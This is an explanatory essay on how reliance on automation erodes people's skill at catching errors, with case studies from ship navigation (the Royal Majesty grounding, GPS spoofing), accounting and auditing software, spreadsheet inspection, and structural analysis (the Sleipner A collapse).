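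The investigators blamed the company's training and the design of the equipment as well as the officers' overreliance on automation. None of the four officers had served on a ship with such a system before, and the second officer had learned to use it in three weeks on the job. GPS had also worked well for more than three years, so an officer who never looked at Loran-C would have had little reason to regret it. The autopilot's manual warned that if the system worked faultlessly, "it could happen that the navigator loses interest in overseeing" it. It recommended that a later generation of equipment supervise itself.

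NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to STN Atlas, asked that future systems take positions from several independent receivers, compare them and alert the crew when they differ. On the Royal Majesty, an alarm that tolerated differences of up to two miles between GPS and Loran-C would have sounded on the first afternoon, more than a day before the grounding. But an automatic comparison can miss errors when its inputs are not independent, and the alarm that the officers already trusted was also an automatic comparison.

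Electronic charts, which continuously display the ship's position, later spread to most large ships. They can mislead even when the satellite position is correct. In 2013 the tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait while following its planned route. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that an inexperienced officer had drawn the route across the bank and that nobody had checked it properly. The officer on watch judged the ship's progress only by whether it was on the line and, as on the Royal Majesty, seems to have assumed that being on track meant the ship was safe. He saw the lights marking the bank but did not act on them, and the electronic chart's audible alarm did not work.

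### What moving maps did to pilots

In *The Effects of GPS and Moving Map Displays on Pilot Navigational Awareness* (2007), NASA researcher Stephen Casner studied pilots flying by sight with GPS and a moving map, which shows the aircraft's position as it travels. He compared how aware of their position the pilots believed they were with how they performed on a cross-country route. They did markedly worse than they believed. Skitka similarly found that students' opinions of their monitoring aid were a poor guide to how carefully they checked it.

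In a second experiment, different pilots did the same task but took a more active part in navigating by pointing out geographical features along the way. Their awareness improved significantly. Pointing out features gave them a reason to keep comparing the map with the view from the window, neither of which was better than before.

This is encouraging, because the remedy is simple and leaves the tool in place. But Casner measured how well pilots knew where they were and did not test whether they would notice a false position on the map. A pilot who looks for a river that the map shows below will probably notice if there isn't one, but may accept a different river nearby, as the chief officer accepted the wrong buoy. The technique is also useless in cloud, and hard to keep up when a pilot has to watch for other aircraft or set up equipment.

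The ability to keep track of position may also fade. In a later study led by Casner, 16 airline pilots had kept their manual control skills but had more trouble tracking their position without a map, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*.

### False satellite positions

The Royal Majesty's receiver lost its signal by accident. Ships now also face deliberate interference, mainly jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a false position. The Nautical Institute's *Taking action* explains that the display goes on showing this position as usual.

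In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) mapped suspected spoofing using the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast over about ten weeks from late November 2024. They looked for movements that a ship could not have made, such as travelling over land, exceeding 60 knots or jumping more than five kilometres from the predicted path. They kept only the areas where many ships showed such movements at once, since a fault on one ship would not affect its neighbours. This left 31 areas with persistent anomalies, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of spoofing.

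The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and remained stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the grounding to spoofing and found the same pattern of false positions at the same place in January, so a warning was possible months ahead. But their data come from ships' broadcasts, so they cannot show what the officers on the bridge checked or why those checks did not prevent the grounding.

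In a less serious case, late on 29 January 2026, the crews of seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, noticed that their GPS had failed and radioed the port's traffic service. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, examined tracking data from that hour and found sudden jumps in position. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and another vessel stopped broadcasting its position for nearly an hour. The likely cause was a military GPS test. The weather was clear, the worst jumps lasted only minutes, and all the affected ships reached port safely.

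Those crews had an easy error to catch, because any officer knows without a second instrument that a loaded container ship cannot travel at 100 knots. The Royal Majesty's false position would have passed every test that Raymaker and colleagues applied to single ships. It moved at a normal speed along the intended route, through water deep enough for the ship, and its error grew by only half a mile an hour. If interference shifted a ship's computed position that slowly, the crew would have just as little to notice.

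It is difficult to say how often crews catch false positions. The UK's Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 100 experts and 300 captains for a report on the problem, according to GPS World's *RIN report*. The institute said that interference affected hundreds of vessels a day and was linked to at least two collisions and groundings in 2025. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* notes that the count of collisions and groundings comes from incidents in the mainstream media, so it is presumably an undercount. Even so, the great majority of affected ships evidently came to no harm. Some crews must have noticed and switched to other methods, but others may have been in open water, where a false position does no damage for hours.

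IMCA's *IN 1730* (2026), from a marine contractors' association, describes disruption as routine in certain regions, so crews there have reason to expect it. Disruption was rare off California, and Haley and Goward suspect that many mariners did not know about the scheduled test, although the Coast Guard publishes a monthly list. If officers adjust their checking to the failures they have seen, those in waters where disruption is rare will be the least prepared for it.

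### Alarms, second sources and sextants

Satellite receivers can perform a check like the navigator's triangle. A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the exact time. With a fifth, it can test whether all the signals fit a single position and raise an alarm if they do not. This works well when one satellite is faulty, but a spoofer who imitates all the signals consistently can make them all fit a false position, just as a faulty compass can produce three lines that meet in the wrong place.

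Adding more satellite systems gives limited protection against interference. In October 2025, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *JMIC Advisory Note* (2025) reported interference with equipment that used the American, European and Russian systems. It affected electronic charts, radar plotting, the broadcasts that ships use to identify one another, and distress radio. On a modern bridge, these devices often share the same satellite position, as Akshat Arora, an adviser at a ship insurer, explains in *GNSS disruption at sea* (2026). When an officer sees the same position on four screens, all four may therefore be showing a single measurement.

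Near the coast, navigators can still check a satellite position against radar distances to a headland, visual bearings and depth soundings, none of which depend on the satellite receiver. Far from land, they have fewer independent checks. The United States shut down its Loran-C transmitters in 2010, so a ship on the Royal Majesty's route could no longer compare its satellite position with a Loran-C position, which would have saved the Royal Majesty. International rules do not require a second system of that kind. A ship must carry a receiver for satellite navigation or for a land-based radio system, "or other means", according to the rule quoted in a joint statement by IMO, ICAO and ITU, the UN agencies for shipping, aviation and telecommunications.

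Official advice has therefore returned to the older methods. Under the UK's guidance on electronic aids, *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1*, officers should cross-check positions by other methods, including non-electronic ones. This is a better instruction than the Royal Majesty's half-hourly check because it specifies the source of the second position. On 1 October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency went further and asked shipowners, ports and yacht crews to plan for operating without satellite navigation (*MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS*, Yachting Monthly, 2026). Technical alternatives are being developed, but many are unlikely to be widely available soon.

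The US Naval Academy also resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on electronic systems. An officer uses a sextant to measure the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, a measurement that no transmitter can jam or imitate. A good sight is accurate to a mile or two. By dawn on 10 June, the Royal Majesty was probably about eight miles off its track, so a single careful fix could have exposed the error some 17 hours before the grounding.

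A sextant needs a visible sky, though, and the ship's log recorded cloud for much of that day. Training also restores only the ability to check a position, which the Royal Majesty's officers already had. They knew how to read the Loran-C receiver, which worked in any weather and took seconds to consult, but they had stopped using it to test the GPS.

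## What happened to accountants and auditors who relied on software?

Unlike the Royal Majesty's officers, who still knew how to check the GPS, staff at a Finnish accounting firm who had relied on a program for years found that they could no longer do its work themselves. They did not know about one part of that work. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, reconstruct the case from interviews. The firm, which they call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees, and the unit they studied does the accounts of other companies.

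### What the program did

The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life as depreciation, and the amount in a company's accounts often differs from the amount in its tax return. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts but deducts 25% of the remaining value each year for tax. The tax deductions are €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second, so after two years the two sets of figures differ by €23,750. Someone has to track that gap for every asset, or the mismatch builds up and becomes hard to trace. Finnish law and tax guidance offer little practical help, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

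AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialized program. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences and produced a report that looked just like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, which one accountant, Mary (the names are pseudonyms), pasted into her replies.

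Managers withdrew the program in 2015, although it had worked well. They wanted a single accounting system for the whole company. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to Excel. The employee responsible for keeping colleagues up to date on the rules disliked the decision and soon left.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because the old program had always done it and the accountants had not known it was necessary. An earlier account of the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), adds that the people setting up the new system left out a "luxury feature" that turned out to be the allocation function. The accountants had asked for various features, but not this one, because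 they did not know about it.

AccComp had to hire consultants from the old program's vendor to work out the missing figures. Meanwhile, the accountants relearned the task by looking up old client records in the retired program and working backwards from its results to its method. They also studied the tax rules, consulted other departments and wrote manuals. The firm held workshops on example cases and made chamber of commerce courses compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

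### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with four feedback loops:

- A hard task makes accountants work attentively. They gain skill, and the task slowly becomes easier.
- A hard task makes accountants rely on software, and the task becomes easier at once.
- Reliance makes accountants complacent, so they work less attentively and lose skill. The task becomes harder for them, and they need the software more.
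- Reliance improves the firm's results, so managers become complacent too. They stop insisting on training, and accountants work less attentively still.

Attentive work, in this model, means being aware of the steps in the task, maintaining knowledge of the rules, and assessing the output. At AccComp all three declined. The accountants could press a key to see the program explain its calculations, but they rarely did. Amy, another accountant, often stopped listening in training sessions because she expected the program to handle any change in the law. The accountants also sent the program's reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. These habits presumably reinforced one another, since it is hard to assess a figure without knowing which steps and rules produced it.

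Skill loss usually shows up as mistakes and complaints, but the program prevented both. The tax office had fewer questions, and the firm's auditors raised no objections. Managers saw staff getting more done and never tested their knowledge. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, discovered the skill loss only after the program was gone. When she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

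This is strong evidence that staff could not do the task, but weaker evidence about how they became unable to do it. The researchers interviewed 16 people, but only four had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had measured their skills beforehand. They also missed the program and wanted its functions back, which may have biased their accounts. Amy and Mary had joined at about the time the program arrived, so they had never fully learned the skill.

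The case also provides little direct evidence about error detection, because nobody reported an error by the program. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "complacency" to mean a feeling that all is well, which may have been justified with such a reliable program. But the accountants could no longer tell whether the program deserved their trust. Their manager said in the 2018 paper that people who have lost their know-how will not stop to ask whether a wrong number makes sense.

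### What auditors know without their systems

Large audit firms give their auditors software that leads them through the firm's procedures. These audit support systems differ in how much they leave the auditor to decide. *Audit support systems and decision aids* (Dowling and Leech, 2007) compared the systems of five international firms by how restrictive they were.

In *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) tested whether the amount of support auditors usually got from their firm's system affected what they knew. They asked auditors from three international firms to list the main business risks, such as a client's dependence on one big customer, in an industry they knew well. The auditors did this without using their systems. Those whose usual system gave them less support listed more of the relevant risks.

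The result bears on error detection because an auditor who cannot think of a risk is unlikely to notice that the software has left it out. But the study measured only knowledge. It also compared people at different firms, which may recruit and train differently, and the paper describes itself as exploratory.

Other studies had similar results. *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) describes two of them. In the first, Stuart and Prawitt (2012) compared auditors from two firms, one with much more formal procedures than the other. The two groups did equally well on simple tasks, but auditors from the more formal firm did significantly worse on complex ones. In the second, by McCall and others, novices who used a knowledge management system to complete a learning task outperformed novices working without it, but did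 worse than them once the system was removed. Axelsen's qualitative study, *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge* (2012), found that auditors knew less if they had used an aid for longer, depended on it more or left more routine work to it.

Auditors may not be aware of such gaps. Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology*, interviewed auditors at one of the four largest firms about its new support system. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018), in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?*, report that new auditors felt they knew much more with the system than they would have without it. Experienced auditors complained that the system kept them from focusing where they thought they should. For example, reviewers had to sign off every minor document before moving on to the high-risk areas.

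Firms now say they are taking precautions with AI. For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, most of them partners or managers at audit firms, in 2025 or shortly before. The firms restricted AI to narrow tasks, trained junior staff and generally left its use optional, although managers who didn't use it had to explain why. These precautions seem sensible, but the interviews cannot show whether they work, because managers can miss problems, as AccComp's did until they took the program away.

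### The theory of technology dominance

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998. Large professional firms had promoted expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, and then largely abandoned them within about a decade. The theory tries to explain why the firms abandoned them and what happens to people who rely on such tools. Dominance means the user defers to the tool instead of deciding jointly with it. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) lists the eight original propositions and revises them.

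The theory predicts that novices will rely on the tool because they have no other way to solve the problem. They are also the most likely to make poor decisions with a tool that works at an expert's level, since they cannot judge its advice. Experts are predicted to rely on a tool when the task is complex, the tool is familiar and its reasoning resembles their own. If the tool works at their level, relying on it should improve their decisions, but years of use should erode skill and slow the growth of the whole profession's knowledge. The 2022 version adds that experts who leave decisions to the system for long enough drift back toward the level of novices and become just as vulnerable.

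The evidence from other fields is mixed. In Liu's reanalysis, wrong advice harmed the non-experts more than the dermatology participants, as the theory predicts, though the two groups did different tasks. But in the British mammography trial with 50 readers, prompts seem to have harmed the best readers. The theory mainly concerns tools that are better than their users, whereas those readers were better than the software on difficult cancers.

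### Teaching novices through the screen

If novices fail to learn because the tool does the thinking, a different design might teach them while they work. Arnold and colleagues tried this with 67 junior accountants in Australia with an average of 21 months' experience in insolvency. Insolvency accountants take over a failing company and decide whether to sell it, close it or keep it running. Over three days of training, the participants worked through reenactments of real cases, most of them with an expert system that recommended what to do.

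The researchers varied two features. The screen listed 25 pieces of information about the company, either alphabetically or grouped as 14 experienced practitioners had grouped them. Explanations of the system's reasoning appeared either automatically, starting with definitions and becoming more advanced over the three days, or only when the user asked. Before and after the training, participants arranged the 25 items to show how closely related they thought the items were. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the experts' arrangement.

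| Screen layout | Explanations | Final score | Change over the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | On request | 0.197 | −0.015 |
| Alphabetical | Automatic | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| Expert | On request | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Expert | Automatic | 0.274 | +0.036 |

Arnold and colleagues conclude that both features helped, but the evidence for the layout is much stronger. Their p-values, which appear to come from one-sided tests, are 0.01 for the layout and 0.10 for the explanations. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.03 and 0.20, so the benefit of automatic explanations could easily be due to chance. Firms also chose which session to send people to, and everyone in a session used the same version, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

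Memory may also explain some of the layout result, because participants who used the expert layout had spent two days looking at the experts' arrangement before producing their own in the test. The experiment also measured only how people organized their knowledge. The researchers did not plant wrong recommendations in the system to see who would reject them.

Adding automatic explanations to the expert layout made almost no difference to the final score. Arnold and colleagues had warned that so much information might overload users and interfere with learning, citing work that included Rose and Wolfe's (2000) study of how the design of a computerized tax aid affects what people learn from it. Overload could explain the result, or the layout may already have taught participants most of what the explanations would have.

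### Mistakes that users let through

A few studies come closer to measuring error detection. Auditors rate the risk of misstatement in different parts of a client's accounts and test more where the risk is high. Some firms give them electronic forms prefilled with last year's ratings, which are wrong wherever the risk has changed. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* cites a 2018 study by Bonner, Majors and Ritter, which found that auditors were more likely to keep last year's rating on such forms than on blank ones. If the risk has risen, they may test too little and miss a misstatement.

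Auditors with blank forms can still look up last year's ratings in a separate file, so they have the same information as auditors whose forms are already filled in with those ratings. The auditors with filled-in forms do worse because the old answer is already in the space for the new one. Firms could reduce this commission error by leaving the space empty, but filled-in forms make audits more uniform.

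Seow (2011) provides evidence of omission errors. According to Seethamraju and Hecimovic, novices who had to explore for themselves identified more weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who relied on a system. A weakness might be that the same employee can approve and pay an invoice. The system users did worse at the search itself, which is more direct evidence than a test of what they remember about controls.

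Tax software can cause the opposite mistake, making people see problems that aren't there. According to Sutton and colleagues (2018), Masselli and others (2002) found that prompts in tax software made taxpayers less confident in their decisions, so they paid more tax than they owed. Experienced users considered such prompts without overreacting, according to Seethamraju and Hecimovic, who cite Noga and Arnold (2002). Sutton and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people learn less when they use automated tax systems. Both findings can be true, because experienced users may be resisting bad prompts with knowledge they acquired before they had the software. If so, years of use alone may not make today's novices equally resistant.

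### The trial balance and the spreadsheet

Long before computers, bookkeepers had a check that could catch errors no one suspected. In double-entry bookkeeping, they record every transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. If a company pays €540 in rent, they debit €540 to rent and credit €540 to cash. From time to time they list all the account balances in a trial balance, where total debits must equal total credits. If someone wrote €450 instead of €540 on one side, the totals will differ by €90. A difference divisible by nine often means that someone has swapped two digits.

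Like the navigator's triangle, the trial balance mechanically exposes some errors and misses others. The totals still agree if the bookkeeper forgets the rent payment, records it twice, puts it in the wrong account or writes the same wrong amount, €450, on both sides. The trial balance probably didn't expose AccComp's missing allocations either, since omitting a whole entry leaves debits and credits equal.

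Accounting software has made the trial balance much less useful as a check. The user typically enters an amount once and the program posts it to both accounts, so the totals agree even if the amount is wrong. Because the software prevents the errors that the trial balance was good at catching, the errors that remain are ones it cannot catch. An accountant who still takes matching totals as a sign of accuracy is making the same mistake as the Royal Majesty's officers, who trusted their autopilot's alarm.

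A spreadsheet has no such built-in check. Anyone can click on a cell and read the formula, but inspectors still miss many errors. Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 information systems students to inspect it, first alone and then in groups of three. He reports in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* that they found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups, although he had taken steps to keep them from rushing. In earlier experiments, he notes, people inspecting computer programs caught only about half of the errors.

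The groups never found an error that all their members had missed alone. They only pooled what the members had already found. If each student had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, three students together would have found 95%:

1 − (1 − 0.63)³ = 0.95

The actual figure of 83% suggests that some errors were hard for everyone to catch, so a second or third reviewer helped less than one might expect.

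These experiments measured error detection directly, but under unusual conditions. The students knew they were looking for errors and had no other task, whereas an accountant usually opens a spreadsheet to get a number. On the other hand, the students were not experts and had not built the spreadsheet. An experienced accountant might have noticed some implausible results without reading the formulas.

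Even careful inspection often leaves errors in a spreadsheet. In laboratory studies, people typically make mistakes in 1% to 5% of the cells they fill in. Suppose a spreadsheet has 200 formulas, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer finds 63% of the errors. About four formulas will be wrong, and there is a 77% chance that the reviewer will miss at least one. With a group that finds 83% of the errors, the chance is about 49%. Yet Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, concluded that inspecting every cell was the only method with demonstrated success.

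## What happened to engineers who were given structural analysis software?

An engineer can test a structural program's results without knowing how the program works, because the forces on a building that stands still must balance. The ground must push up exactly as hard as the building pushes down, and the forces on every wall and beam inside must balance too. In 1991 an offshore platform sank after its designers relied on results that would have failed such a test.

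### How finite element analysis works

Engineers have textbook formulas for the forces in a simple beam, but not for a curved wall with holes in it. Finite element analysis replaces the awkward shape with a mesh of small, simple blocks, or elements, which join at points known as nodes. For each element, the program has a formula relating the forces at its nodes to how far those nodes move. It combines the formulas into one large set of equations:

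K u = f

Here f lists the loads, u lists the unknown movements of the nodes, and K describes how stiff the structure is. The program solves for u and uses the movements to compute how much each element deforms. It then uses the deformation to compute the stress, or force per unit area, inside each element.

The stresses are approximate. A finer mesh usually improves them but takes more computing time. The engineer also chooses the shape of the elements, how the supports behave and where the loads act. According to the Ship Structure Committee's *Guideline for Evaluation of Finite Elements and Results* (1996), these choices can lead different analysts to significantly different results for the same structure. It adds that a poor analysis is not always obvious, and that the person approving it may not know the method or the software well.

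A wrong result can come from the program, the model or the input. In a program error, the software contains a mistake, such as a faulty formula or a wrong strength for a standard beam. In a model error, the program correctly analyzes a model that doesn't represent the structure accurately, perhaps because the engineer treated a joint as rigid when it can turn, or used too coarse a mesh. In an input error, the engineer enters a wrong number, such as a load of 0.5 instead of 5.

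The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut, which collapsed in 1978, was designed using wrong inputs and a wrong computer model. Thomas (2009), in *If You Want it Done Right, Do it Yourself*, a column by a practising engineer, notes that the designers assumed a permanent load 20% too low. Some bars also ran twice as far between braces as they did in the computer model. The load that buckles a slender bar falls with the square of that distance, so such a bar would have about a quarter of its calculated strength.

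Thomas argues that a thorough hand check should have revealed these errors because it forces the engineer to reconsider each assumption. But the check would have helped catch the mistake in the roof's assumed weight only if the engineer had recalculated that weight instead of copying it.

### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. Its concrete base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. The small triangular spaces between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and so filled with seawater, which their walls had to keep out of the shafts.

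On 23 August 1991 the builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for attaching the deck, a step that would take it about 20 metres deeper than it would ever be in service. About five metres short of the planned depth, a tricell wall failed, and water poured into a shaft faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the value of the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million.

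The base had to float, so the designers could not make every wall much thicker. They worked with unusually small safety margins and specified outer walls of 490 millimetres instead of 500, which left little spare strength to cover a large error in the calculated forces.

The builder, Norwegian Contractors, had divided the structure into 23,000 elements. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the platform, found that the calculated shear forces in the failed area were only 53% of the correct values. Shear forces tend to slide one slice of a wall past the next. Later accounts put the shortfall in the calculated forces at about 45%.

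The steel reinforcement was also poorly arranged. The lower part of the tricell walls contained stirrups, which are steel ties that help concrete resist shear, but these stopped just below where the wall failed. Collins and Vecchio studied the failure for the firm that had designed the reinforcement. They calculated that the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher, or if certain other bars had been about half a metre longer. Either change would probably have let the base survive the lowering, though without the intended safety margin.

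### The calculation that would have exposed the error

An engineer could have found the shear at the ends of the wall in a few minutes. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a teaching exercise from an engineering simulation association, treats the wall as a beam with water pressing evenly along its length. In its simplified geometry the wall is about five metres long. Because the two ends are alike, each must carry half the load:

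shear at each end = pressure × length / 2

The planned depth would have put about 70 metres of water against the wall, according to Collins and colleagues. Each metre adds about 10 kilonewtons per square metre, so the pressure would have been about 700. For a strip of wall one metre high:

700 × 5 / 2 = 1,750 kilonewtons

Each end of the strip had to support 1,750 kilonewtons, the weight of nearly 180 tonnes. The computer's figure would have been about 930 kilonewtons, 53% of the correct value. At that figure, the two ends together would have supported 1,860 kilonewtons, while the water pushed with 3,500. Nothing else held the strip in place, so the calculation left almost half the load unaccounted for.

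The calculation needs no information about the concrete or the stiffness of the corners. Other quantities do depend on stiffness, including the bending at the end of the wall, which NAFEMS also estimated by hand by assuming that the corner could not turn. A detailed computer model gave about seven eighths of that value, so the hand estimate was safe and still accurate enough to design with.

Even the correct shear might not have saved the platform. The building code's formula overestimated the wall's strength, predicting failure at 120 metres of water when the wall actually failed at about 65. With the usual safety factor of 1.5, the wall needed to withstand 105 metres, so an engineer who combined the correct shear with the code's formula might still have approved it. But the margin would have looked thin, which could have prompted further checks. Statoil's investigators likewise concluded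 that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

### How the computer's figure came to be wrong

The shear in such a wall is zero in the middle and grows steadily towards the ends. The type of element that NAFEMS tested gives the stress at its own centre, so the engineer has to work out the value at the end of the wall. With rectangular elements this is easy even on a coarse mesh, because the stress halfway between the middle and the end is correct and the engineer can double it to get the stress at the end.

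Norwegian Contractors had used distorted elements to fit the corners. When NAFEMS tried a similar mesh, the shear was about 48% wrong even at the centre of the element. Using the centre value for the end of the wall increased the error to about 62%. But the program also calculates the forces at the nodes, and in the NAFEMS model these gave the correct shear however coarse the mesh was. The Sleipner engineers may therefore have been able to get the correct shear from the nodal forces in their own model.

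*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), based partly on interviews with the engineers, shows that they had considered the distorted elements. The firm that would design the reinforcement raised the subject in October 1988, and an outside reviewer expressed concern about long, narrow elements. Two consultants then examined every distorted element. Those in the tricells were 13 and 26 degrees away from a right angle, and according to the team's handbook, results were generally good up to 45 degrees. An earlier platform had used similar elements in another part of its structure. The consultants recommended changes elsewhere, but the team did not change the elements in the tricells.

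A design change had also made the mesh coarser. The tricell walls turned out to be too long for their thickness, so the engineers shortened them by filling in the sharp corners with concrete, which their colleagues thought was a smart solution. This reduced the number of elements along each wall from six to four. The team expected the reduction to make no difference, but they learned after the accident that six would have been about right.

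Wackers concludes that the judgments were reasonable at the time and came to look like errors only after the platform sank. This is fairly persuasive for the mesh, since no rule forbade those elements, but less so for the shear force, which an engineer could have checked without judging the choice of elements. A professor in Trondheim told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong.

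But the student would first have had to choose that wall. The software tested several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads and identified the critical places, which the engineers could then check by hand. It did not identify the ends of the tricell walls as critical, because the calculated shear there was too low and the calculated strength too high. The engineers did not use the software for their hand checks, but they relied on it to decide what to check. A radiologist who examines only the areas that software has marked on a mammogram has the same problem.

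Thomas describes an everyday version of this omission error. Some programs colour overloaded beams red, and an engineer may assume that a model with no red is safe. But the program may not have tested for torsion (twisting) unless the engineer selected that option in a submenu.

The Sleipner engineers had a reason apart from the software to look at the tricells. Tricell corners had cracked during the construction of another platform in the 1970s, and the builder had changed its designs as a result. Someone also proposed putting a minimum amount of reinforcement at every height, regardless of the computer results. The engineers rejected the idea, partly because of weight and cost and partly because they trusted the calculations.

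The formal quality procedures also failed to catch the error. Statoil's investigators found few independent evaluations of the results. The company's eleven earlier platforms of this type had all been successful, though outside firms had done the main computer analysis for them. As with the Royal Majesty's GPS, years of good results had given people little reason to check.

### How engineers find mistakes

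Accidents like Sleipner don't show the errors that engineers catch in time. To study those, Hanson (2006) interviewed 35 structural engineers at nine firms for *Quick Methods*. Their experience ranged from less than a year to 55 years, with a median of eight. They described 67 specific occasions when someone had found an unreasonable result, as well as 20 common problems and how they would find them.

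| How engineers found the problem | Number of the 87 |
|---|---|
| Comparing two methods or situations | 23 |
| Recognizing something from previous projects | 22 |
| Discovering it during or after construction | 14 |
| Rules of thumb | 7 |
| Visualizing how forces reach the ground | 5 |
| Other methods, mostly procedural | 14 |
| Could not remember | 2 |

The comparisons included hand calculations against computer results and one program against another. Either kind could have exposed the Sleipner error. After the accident, different software calculated much higher shear forces, and the program that Collins and Vecchio used predicted failure at 62 metres of water, close to the actual 65. A computer can therefore provide an independent check, as long as the check does not repeat the same modelling choices.

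Engineers found mistakes in their own work on 28 of the 67 specific occasions, and in a colleague's work on the other 39. Hanson takes this as evidence for having a second person check the work, but adds that people may prefer not to talk about their own mistakes, and that many of those interviewed spent much of their time reviewing. Hanson's longer analysis of the interviews, *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (2020), concludes that designers should share responsibility for quality control with reviewers.

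The numbers are based on what people remembered, include mistakes unrelated to software, and leave out errors nobody has noticed, so they do not show what share of errors engineers catch. But 14 of the 87 were found only during or after construction, when mistakes are expensive to fix, so office checks evidently miss many of them.

Hanson turned the most common methods into ten questions, several of them about whether the structure behaves as expected. For example, the engineer looks at the computer's drawing of the bent structure and checks that the beams that should sag most do. If a column starts leaning at its very base, the engineer may have told the program that the support can turn when it should be fixed.

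Other questions are about size. A steel beam's depth is usually about 1/24 of its length, so a 12-metre beam should be about half a metre deep. If one beam on a floor is much larger than its neighbours, the engineer should be able to explain why. The remaining checks include comparing the design with similar buildings, tracing sideways forces such as wind down to the foundations, and confirming that the connections in the drawings match those in the model.

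### Adding up the reactions

Two of Hanson's questions are direct checks that the forces balance. The upward forces at the supports, or reactions, must add up to the weight of the building and everything in it, and the horizontal reactions must equal the total sideways load.

Suppose a building has three floors and a roof, each measuring 30 by 20 metres. The engineer expects each level to weigh about 6 kilonewtons per square metre, including people and furniture. The total should be:

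4 × (30 × 20) × 6 = 14,400 kilonewtons

If the program's vertical reactions add up to only 10,800 kilonewtons instead of 14,400, the missing 3,600 is exactly the load of one level, so the engineer has probably forgotten to enter it. A total ten times too high would suggest a misplaced decimal point or the wrong units.

The engineer has to estimate the weight independently of the program. The program calculates reactions that balance the loads it is given, so the two will match even if those loads leave out a whole floor.

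Even a good estimate of the total weight will not reveal a load on the wrong floor, because the total stays the same. It would probably not have revealed the Sleipner error either. The forces at the nodes balance the loads on any mesh, so the platform's overall reactions would have looked right. The force was missing only from the stresses the engineers used to design the wall. To find the error, they would have had to check whether the forces balanced the loads on that wall alone.

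Some errors don't affect whether the forces balance. The Structural Engineer's *CROSS Safety Report* (April 2026) described a program whose database contained wrong data for a steel section, one of the standard shapes in which manufacturers sell beams. An engineer had found the mistake and told CROSS, a confidential reporting scheme for structural safety. If a database listed a beam at twice its real strength, the program could calculate the forces on it correctly and still approve it when it was too weak.

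Comparing the entry with the manufacturer's printed tables would expose such an error at once. A rule of thumb might also expose it, if the beam looked too shallow for its span. But a colleague whose program used the same data would get the same wrong answer, which is presumably why the report recommends several kinds of quality assurance.

### Can students learn to recognize a wrong result?

Comparison, rules of thumb and visualization accounted for 35 of the 87 cases, and Hanson believes that all three can be taught. He has tried to teach them to civil engineering students at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology. In his test, students choose the most reasonable of several answers to a structural problem and justify their choice.

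Hanson reports in *Blinded by the Byte* that, at first, practising engineers chose the most reasonable answer almost twice as often as students who had taken traditional courses. He then spent 14 years teaching students how to evaluate results. Those students came much closer to the practitioners in choosing the most reasonable answer. Students in the compulsory course justified their choices almost as well as the practitioners did, and those in a more advanced elective justified theirs better than the practitioners.

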